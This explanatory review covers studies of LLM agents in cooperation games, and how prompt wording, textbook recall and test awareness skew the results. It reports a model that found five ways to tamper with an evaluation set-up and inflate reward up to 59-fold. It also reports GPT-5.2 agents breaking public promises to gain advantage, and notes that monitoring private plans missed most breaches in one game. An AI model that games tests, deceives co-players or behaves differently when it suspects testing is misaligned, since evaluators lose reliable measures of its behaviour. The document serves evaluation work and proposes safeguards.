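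The extra feedback hardly affected efficiency in Gathering but raised it in Cleanup, by 20% with Claude and 54% with Gemini. Gallego's explanation is that, as mentioned earlier, the return alone doesn't show whether the agents are cleaning too little or too much. Low sustainability suggests too little cleaning, and low equality suggests too much, since the cleaners then give up reward while others eat. The programs are consistent with this explanation. With the full feedback, the models wrote schedules that sent out more cleaners as waste built up, and with the return alone they wrote fixed roles.

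The evidence is weak because each setting was run only three times. Even for Gemini in Cleanup, the individual results overlap, ranging from 1.16 to 2.57 with the return alone and from 1.44 to 3.49 with everything.

In *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines*, Gallego let another model, Claude Opus 4.6, redesign the whole process, including the prompts, the feedback and the library of helper functions. Efficiency in Cleanup rose from 1.93 to 3.20 with Gemini and from 0.86 to 3.12 with Claude Sonnet. These runs aimed to raise the group's total, and the resulting programs gave some agents the cleaning job permanently. With Gemini, the worst-off agent lost 211 points per episode, but it gained 290 when the aim was to help the worst-off agent. All four runs with this second aim introduced some way of sharing the work, usually a rota, while none of the four runs that aimed at the total did. With Claude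 Sonnet, this fairness reduced efficiency to 2.57.

Programs may also be able to tamper with the test, a risk that ordinary agents do not pose. When Gallego prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to attack the set-up used in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, it found five ways, some of which altered the game directly. They raised the reward by up to 59 times and improved the social measures too. A tester should give programs a read-only copy of the world and check how any unusually good score was achieved.

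### One program for every agent

In both studies, a single program controlled all the agents, which removes the dilemma. In the public goods game described earlier, each of the five players always gains 0.4 by keeping its point. But if one program decides for all five and its score is their average return, it scores 3 when everyone contributes. If one player keeps its point, that player gets 3.4 but the average drops to 2.6. A program written to maximise the average will therefore make everyone contribute, even if its author is selfish.

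*Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* makes the same point about its own results. Cooperation there is a joint optimisation, like one owner scheduling ten machines, rather than an equilibrium among self-interested agents. An efficiency of 3.20 therefore does not show that a self-interested agent would clean the river.

This also changes the meaning of aggression. When the return was the only feedback, some programs for Gathering contained elaborate rules for combat. Those agents were shooting at copies of themselves, so any apples the shooter gained at its victim's expense did not raise the average. The shooting was therefore bad planning, though it could be exploitation if the shooter had its own reward.

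A tester can restore the dilemma by freezing nine copies of a cooperative program and asking the model to write a tenth that maximises only its own agent's return. In Cleanup, the obvious strategy is to let the other nine clean. If the tenth agent gains and the others lose, the original program is exploitable. A stricter test would have a separate session write each of the ten programs, with each program scored on its own agent's return.

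### Five models in a shared-risk game

Games in which each agent makes its own choices give better evidence about individual models. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested five models that companies offer for everyday use. In the game, six players start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units to a pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120 units, everyone keeps what they have left. If it falls short, everyone loses everything with probability p.

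If all six pay 20, each keeps 20. If nobody pays, each keeps 40(1 − p) on average. Paying is therefore better for the group only when p is above one half, and it has no benefit when p is zero.

Playing with copies of themselves, GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 paid roughly 20 units each at every risk level from 10% to 100%. Grok 4.20 paid far more than necessary. At zero risk, every model except GPT-5.6 Luna still paid about its usual amount. A tester who had tried only a risk of 90% would have seen Gemini reach the target every time with perfectly equal payments, and might have put this down to concern for the group. The zero-risk games make that unlikely, since paying there helps nobody. (Paying at a low but positive risk is less telling, because a very cautious player might do it.)

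Huynh and colleagues also paired each model with five scripted partners. When the partners contributed 4 units every round, they reached the target by themselves after six rounds. Grok still contributed an average of 16.2 units after that point, and Qwen contributed 8.1. The prompt did not show the running total, so arithmetic errors may explain some of this. GPT-5.6 Luna contributed only 4.5 units in the whole game, and nothing after the target was reached.

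Mixing models exposed a weakness in some of them that self-play had not shown. Groups of six Gemini agents always reached the target, but groups of five Gemini agents and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen tended to contribute 2 units in each of the first nine rounds and nothing in the last, which left the pool at 118, short of the target.

Qwen's failure to make one more payment usually isn't exploitation, though it looks like it, because Qwen loses by it too. At a 90% risk of loss, Qwen's 22 remaining units are worth 2.2 on average, only slightly more than its partners' average of 2. One more payment would have secured Qwen 20. Even at a 10% risk, it expects 19.8 instead of 20.

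### Repeated games with current models

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* covers a larger set of 25 models in 38 games. Cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The ranking between these two should be interpreted carefully because the models did not all face the same co-players. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played each other as well as fixed strategies. The other nine, including Opus, played only fixed strategies, once per combination.

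How often a reciprocating model cooperates depends heavily on its partner. Opus cooperated 92.8% of the time after its co-player cooperated and 4.5% of the time after its co-player defected. At those rates, it would cooperate in about 84% of rounds with a partner that cooperates 90% of the time, and in about 13% with one that cooperates 10% of the time. GPT-5 Nano's rates were 2.1% and 1.0%, so it would almost always defect, whoever its partner was. The gap between these two models reflects a real difference in their behavior, but a ten-point difference between two reciprocating models could come entirely from their partners.

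The prompt stated the number of rounds. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to the ninth round of ten and never in the last. Opus still cooperated in 56.9% of last rounds, which, according to the study, suggests that Opus may value cooperation for its own sake. But a tit-for-tat player would also cooperate in the last round if its partner had cooperated in the round before, so simple reciprocity explains the figure equally well.

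Some models defect without being provoked. In two of the games in *CoopEval* (2026), GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen-30B often defected in the first round, before they had anything to retaliate against, even when they would meet the same co-players again.

Results for one version of a model also don't reliably predict results for the next, so testers have to repeat the test with every release. Cooperation fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% with GPT-5 Mini, and rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash.

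### Recognising a textbook game

A model trained on descriptions of an experiment may reproduce the published result instead of responding to the payoffs. The usual precaution is to rename the actions and change the story, but the model may still recognise the game's structure. A stronger control is to change the payoffs so that the textbook move is a bad choice.

Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, tested twelve small open models. In one version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating always gave the higher payoff, so a player gained nothing by defecting at the end. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but defected in 32% of last rounds, which would make sense in the standard game but not in this version.

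Bin Tareaf used the same idea in a bargaining game, where one player offers a share of 100 points and the other accepts or rejects it. A player who rejects an offer normally gets nothing, but in the altered version they got 40 points. The only model trained to reason at length was also the only one that switched from rejecting to accepting at the right point. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer, including offers of 10 points.

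A tester can easily ask a model in a separate session whether it knows the game, but this does not replace changing the payoffs. In these experiments, the models' answers did not predict their behavior.

### Small changes of wording

In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) told pairs of GPT-5.2 agents that they were strategic players who wanted to maximise their payoff. Cooperation in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma was 76 percentage points lower when this description was a bulleted list instead of a paragraph. The format mattered about as much for Claude Haiku 4.5, about half as much for Gemini 2.5 Flash and hardly at all for DeepSeek-V3.2. Bin Tareaf found that listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered Qwen3-14B's cooperation by 58 points.

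The amount of history in the prompt can also affect how much a model cooperates. In *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 99% of rounds when it saw only the previous round and in 25% when it saw the last 80. Three other models stayed at or very near 100% throughout.

Testers can avoid relying on a single wording by writing several prompts with the same content, randomising the order and names of the actions, and reporting the spread of results. Wordings need to be sampled just as training runs do, because more games with one prompt only give a more precise estimate for that prompt. Suppose cooperation has a standard deviation of 20 points between wordings and 40 points between games with the same wording. A thousand games with one wording would estimate average cooperation across wordings with a standard error of about 20 points, while 20 games with each of ten wordings would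 reduce it to about 7.

### What the prompt asks for

Prompts can encourage cooperation without using the word. In their original prompt, Huynh and colleagues called the pool a "climate account" and said that the group "must" reach the target. They compared this prompt with a neutral version and with a second neutral version, which added that only the model's own final payoff mattered. The table gives the average payment per player at zero risk, where paying is always a waste.

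| Model | Original | Neutral | Neutral, own payoff stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 |

Removing the loaded words changed little, but stating the goal stopped most of the waste. Even with the goal stated, most models did not adjust their payments to the risk. Claude and Gemini paid about 20 units at both 10% and 90% risk, and only GPT-5.6 Luna's payment clearly changed, rising from 7.7 to 20.1 units.

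A model that becomes selfish when told to is following instructions, so a selfish prompt alone doesn't show what the model would do by default. A fuller test would compare prompts that give the model no goal, the goal of increasing its own return, or the goal of increasing the group's return, with everything else kept the same. Huynh and colleagues note that, because they did not include a group goal, they cannot tell whether the models responded to having a clear goal or to the goal being selfish.

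### Suspecting a test

A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use, or may play the way it thinks the experimenter wants. A model could also recognise the Prisoner's Dilemma without suspecting a test, and still believe that the stakes are real.

None of the experiments above isolates this effect, but it may have influenced one of them. The prompt that stated the selfish goal also mentioned that the model was in a paid experiment, which could explain some of the drop in the last column of the table. Testing four prompts would separate the two changes: one that mentions the experiment, one that states the goal, one that does both and one that does neither.

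A second control is to hide the same payoffs in an ordinary task, such as several software agents sharing a computing budget, and compare the model's choices with those it makes in the openly labelled game. Afterwards, in a separate session, the tester can ask the model how likely each prompt is to have come from a test. If the model gives the same estimate for both versions, the disguise failed, and the tester can't use the comparison to learn whether suspicion affects the model's choices.

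### Saying one thing and doing another

In the shared-risk game, Huynh and colleagues also asked the models which strategy would earn more on average. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly answered correctly, and their answers changed with the risk, but their payments stayed almost the same. A questionnaire alone would have made these models look much more responsive to risk than they were.

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separated words from actions more finely by having five agents write a private plan, make a public announcement and then act in each round. In one game, the Diner's Dilemma, friends split a bill equally, so each is tempted to order something expensive. GPT-5.2 agents went against their announcements in 96.7% of cases and Llama 4 Maverick agents in 98.4%. The GPT agents announced cheap meals and ordered expensive ones, which left everyone with 2 points,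 while the Llama agents did the reverse and everyone got almost 3. A test that only counted broken promises would have put the cooperative Llama agents in the same class as the GPT agents, which defected.

Honesty in one game does not carry over to another. GPT-5.2 broke only 15.3% of its announcements in a game where the reward depends on the group's lowest effort. Claude Opus 4.6 broke between 0% and 61.9% of its announcements, depending on the game. Selfish models can also differ in honesty. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), a Grok model and a Qwen model both gave little or nothing to a common pot when they could not communicate. When agents could talk, Grok rarely deceived anyone, while Qwen broke 13.3% of its explicit promises.

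Private plans are no more reliable. In the games with the most broken promises, more than 90% of the breaches appeared in the plans. But in a game where one player must make a sacrifice to save the group, only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's breaches did, so a tester who monitored its plans would have missed nearly all of them. The plan is also text generated by the model, and may not describe what produced the action.

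Testers should score an agent's actions and record its plans and promises separately. They can check a stated reason by changing the circumstance it refers to. If a model says it defected because its partner had defected, the tester can rerun the same round with a history in which the partner cooperated. If the model defects again, its partner's defection does not fully explain its choice.
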